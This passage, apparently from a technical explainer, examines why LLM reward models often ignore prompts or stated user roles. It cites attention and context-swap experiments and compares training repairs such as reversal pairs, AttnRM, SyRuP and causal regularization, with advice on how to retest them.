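Dou and colleagues attribute these results to the model's attention weights, which control how much information passes to each token from earlier ones. They found that 60 to 89 percent of the attention, depending on the layer, went to two special markers, one before the context and one after it. The whole context received 5 to 22 percent and the response 6 to 20 percent. By this measure, the model used the response about as little as the context, although its accuracy must have come largely from the response.

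Attention weights can mislead because information can reach the last token indirectly. The second marker comes after the context, so one layer can move information from the context to the marker, and a later layer can move it from there to the last token. Attention to that marker, which was 27 to 40 percent of the total, may therefore reflect indirect use of the context. A token can also receive a lot of attention without affecting the score. Dou and colleagues found different attention patterns when the model judged correctly and incorrectly, but easy items might produce both the correct judgments and the different pattern. Changing the text and measuring the margin is a more direct test of what the model uses.

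How the text changes also matters. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that grade solutions to mathematical problems. In one experiment, a small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem and a reward model chose one. The table gives the average share of problems solved across four test sets.

| What the reward model received | Problems solved |
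|---|---|
| No reward model | 24.8% |
| The question and the solution | 35.2% |
| The solution only | 32.2% |
| The solution with a question from another problem | 24.0% |

The reward model kept about 70 percent of its benefit when the question was removed, but lost all of it when given the wrong question. Changing the numbers in a question also affected the scores more than deleting the question did. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models assess whether a solution is consistent rather than whether it answers the question.

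The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. A written solution usually repeats the important parts of the problem, so a good grader could often judge it without seeing the question. When the question comes from another problem, all eight solutions are wrong, so even a perfect grader would do no better than chance. The drop to 24.0 percent is therefore what one would expect of a model that does use the question.

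Deleting a role is a weak test, because a response written for an oncologist may still reveal its intended reader. Replacing the role with another is more informative if each response suits one of the roles. If the new role is chosen at random, the tester may have no right answer to compare against.

### Why ordinary training allows this

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, used an open reward model to score response pairs from its training data under prompts drawn from other items. The margins between their scores stayed centered on the original values. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that scores drop sharply under a random prompt, because both responses can lose the same amount.

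One explanation for why a reward model ignores the prompt is that a given pair of responses usually appears under only one prompt in the training data, so the model is almost never trained on the same two responses with the opposite label. It can reduce its training loss without using the prompt by learning which features preferred responses tend to have, such as length or a confident tone.

Once the network has learned such a shortcut, training pushes it less to learn anything else. In Bradley-Terry training, the strength of the correction from each pair is one minus the probability the model gives to the response the human chose. This strength is 0.5 when the two responses have equal rewards, but about 0.05 when length alone has put the chosen response ahead by a margin of 3. The pair then contributes about a tenth as much to learning how the role matters.

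Mao and colleagues split each margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part:

$$m(x) = m_{\text{related}}(x) + m_{\text{free}}$$

They choose the prompt-free part so that, after subtracting it, the model has no overall preference between the two responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(m(x) - m_{\text{free}})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average covers the prompts that could have produced the two responses. It falls steadily as $m_{\text{free}}$ rises, so bisection can find the right value without an additional model.

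When two roles are equally likely, the calculation gives the same quantities as the last diagnostic check. For margins of 2.7 and 1.3, the prompt-free part is 2.0 and the prompt-related parts are +0.7 and −0.7. With more prompts, the prompt-free part differs from an ordinary average because extreme margins count for less. Adding a third prompt with a margin of 20 would raise the average to 8 but the prompt-free part to only about 3.2.

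In ordinary datasets, nobody knows which other prompts could have led to the same responses, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. How much of the margin counts as prompt-free depends partly on that fixed weight, and if the original prompt gets all the weight, the whole margin does. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that a real reward model may not divide neatly into prompt-free and prompt-related parts that add up, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score.

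The split determines which pairs to train on first. Training starts with pairs that have a small or negative prompt-free margin, and the others return to the pool for a limited number of further chances. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72 to 82 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 66 to 75 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, so they don't show how well the models use roles.

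Another of their experiments shows a risk of training on reversal pairs. They took comparisons from SHP, a public dataset of Reddit answers, and made reversed copies of half of them. Each copy asked for a response "as long as possible" or "as short as possible", whichever made the rejected response the new winner. Ordinary training on the enlarged dataset lowered RewardBench accuracy to 46.4 percent, from 52.0 percent with the original comparisons alone. The network had learned mostly from length, and its prompt-free margins now favored the responses that people had originally rejected. Giving priority to pairs with small prompt-free margins brought accuracy back to 51.6 percent. Reversal pairs should therefore reverse for many different reasons, or the network may learn one easy rule and apply it everywhere.

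### Comparing the repairs

Fine-tuning on reversal pairs addresses the cause most directly, because no feature of the responses alone can predict the winner in both halves of a pair. Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral RM, the 7-billion-parameter reward model from their earlier comparison, on about 34,000 examples from both versions of their Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset and from UltraFeedback, an ordinary preference dataset.

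| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RPR, criterion stated | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| RPR, scenario only | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench, system prompt | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| Five invented user profiles | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| RewardBench, no added context | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, no added context | 77.6% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, told to prefer bad answers (lower is better) | 64.8% | 51.8% |

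Ordinary accuracy barely fell, so the model became more sensitive to context while keeping its ability to judge general quality. But when the instruction called for the worse answer, the model still chose the better one about half the time. General quality may have outweighed the context in those cases.

AttnRM, the repair that Dou and colleagues propose, changes the training objective instead of the data. A separate language model first marks the parts of the context that matter for judging the response. Training then maximizes

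$$\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}) + \beta Z - \gamma J,$$

where $Z$ is the average attention from the last token to the marked text and $J$ measures how unevenly that attention is spread. The last term prevents the network from raising the average by concentrating on a few tokens. Average accuracy on four test sets from outside the training data rose from 58.8 to 60.7 percent. WARM, an existing method that combines several reward models, reached 60.1 percent without any attention training.

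In a role test, marking the relevant text would be easy because the tester knows which sentence states the role. But increasing attention to "The user is an oncologist" can't teach the network what oncologists need. AttnRM therefore seems best suited to a model that can't carry information about the role to the last token.

*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) gives the system prompt a separate pathway for a similar purpose. It keeps a language model's weights fixed and trains a small scoring component alongside the model. The component stores the system prompt's internal states separately and uses them each time it scores a possible next token, so the system prompt doesn't compete with the rest of the conversation. The 65,000 training pairs suit this purpose well because the rejected response in each pair answers the same request but follows a different system prompt.

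The full method also uses a second signal, which compares the language model's predictions under the real system prompt and a neutral one. On Multifaceted Bench, an AI judge gave the smallest language model's responses an average of 3.25 out of 5 without the method, 3.43 with the scoring component alone, 3.68 with the second signal alone and 3.95 with both. The scoring component alone improved the average less than the second signal alone did.

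Kim and colleagues also ran a useful swap. They graded each response against the rubric for its own system prompt and against rubrics for other system prompts with the same request:

| | Own rubric | Other rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 3.25 | 3.12 |
| With SyRuP | 3.95 | 3.58 |

The scores rose by 0.70 under the right rubric and by 0.46 under the wrong ones, so about two thirds of the improvement was general and only 0.24 points were specific to the system prompt. These figures measure the text that the language model wrote. A developer who wanted to use the component as a reward model would still have to test how it ranks fixed responses.

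The fourth approach adds a signal for whether a response fits its prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the response. They reason that what several responses to one prompt have in common probably reflects the prompt, while features like length and flattery vary. The reconstruction error $s$ then enters the training loss:

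$$-\log \sigma\big((r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + k(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the prompt is easier to recover from the chosen response, the second difference is negative, and the network has to produce a larger margin to reach the same loss. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2 to 86.8 percent for a 9-billion-parameter model.

The decoder distinguished a good response from a restyled copy up to 87.7 percent of the time, but was close to chance at telling chosen from rejected responses. This suggests that it mainly detects padding and drift from the topic, as the method intends. P and T are both on topic, so the signal may not separate them well. It could also favor a response that names its reader, since that would make a prompt with a stated role easier to reconstruct.

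| Repair | What changes | Main result | Evidence about a swapped context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal pairs (Pitis and colleagues) | Training data | 74.9 to 96.2% on scenarios; 67.9 to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench | Direct, though mostly not for roles proper |
| AttnRM (Dou and colleagues) | Attention during training | 58.8 to 60.7% on outside test sets | None from these accuracy figures |
| SyRuP (Kim and colleagues) | Separate pathway, plus a second signal | 3.25 to 3.95 out of 5 for generated text | Swapped rubrics for generated text |
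| Causal regularization (Lu and colleagues) | Training loss | 83.2 to 86.8% on RewardBench | None from this accuracy figure |

Fine-tuning on varied reversal pairs is the best repair to try first for most failures, because it is the only one with direct evidence. P-TTT, which adjusts a model's weights using a person's earlier choices, is an option only if the developer has such choices from people in the role.

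### Testing the repaired model

The rise from 74.9 to 96.2 percent on scenarios probably overstates how much the model learned about context in general. The training and test sets had no prompts in common, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote both with the same instructions and list of criteria categories. It may repeat words from the scenario in the matching response, or express "practical" or "creative" in the same few ways each time. A model that learned these habits would do well on new items from GPT-4 Turbo but less well on items from other writers.

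The results on Multifaceted Bench, which another team built, fit this concern. Fine-tuning removed about 85 percent of the model's errors on RPR scenarios but only a third of its errors on Multifaceted Bench. Part of the difference may come from Multifaceted Bench items with no clear right answer. Its system prompts are also synthetic, so it is a fairly easy test of transfer. Still, the 11-point gain on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence of a general improvement than the 21-point gain on RPR.

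A retest should change one thing at a time:

| What the retest uses | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|
| New wordings of the roles used in training | The model learned particular phrases |
| Roles that were absent from training | It learned a separate rule for each role |
| Items by another author, preferably a person who hasn't seen the training items | It learned the first author's habits |
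| Invariant pairs, such as "The user is the oncologist's patient" | It now reacts to role words wherever they appear |
| Ordinary comparisons with no stated role | The repair damaged its general judgment |

The developer should also train a second copy of the original model on the same data, but with the role texts shuffled so that they no longer predict the winner. This copy should stay near 50 percent on reversal pairs. If its ordinary accuracy rises as much as the repaired model's, the repaired model's improvement in ordinary accuracy came from the additional training rather than from learning about roles.

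Suppose joint accuracy rises from 20 to 85 percent on new items by the original author, but only from 20 to 45 percent on another author's items. Suppose errors on invariant pairs also rise, from 4 to 18 percent. The repair has partly worked, but the model has also learned to react to role words that don't describe the reader. The developer could add invariant pairs to the training data and try again.

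With 200 pairs from the second author, the margin of error on that 45 percent would be about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the gain is real but much smaller than the first test suggested. The developer should keep another set of items unused until the repairs are finished, because each change made in response to a test result fits the model a little more closely to that test.
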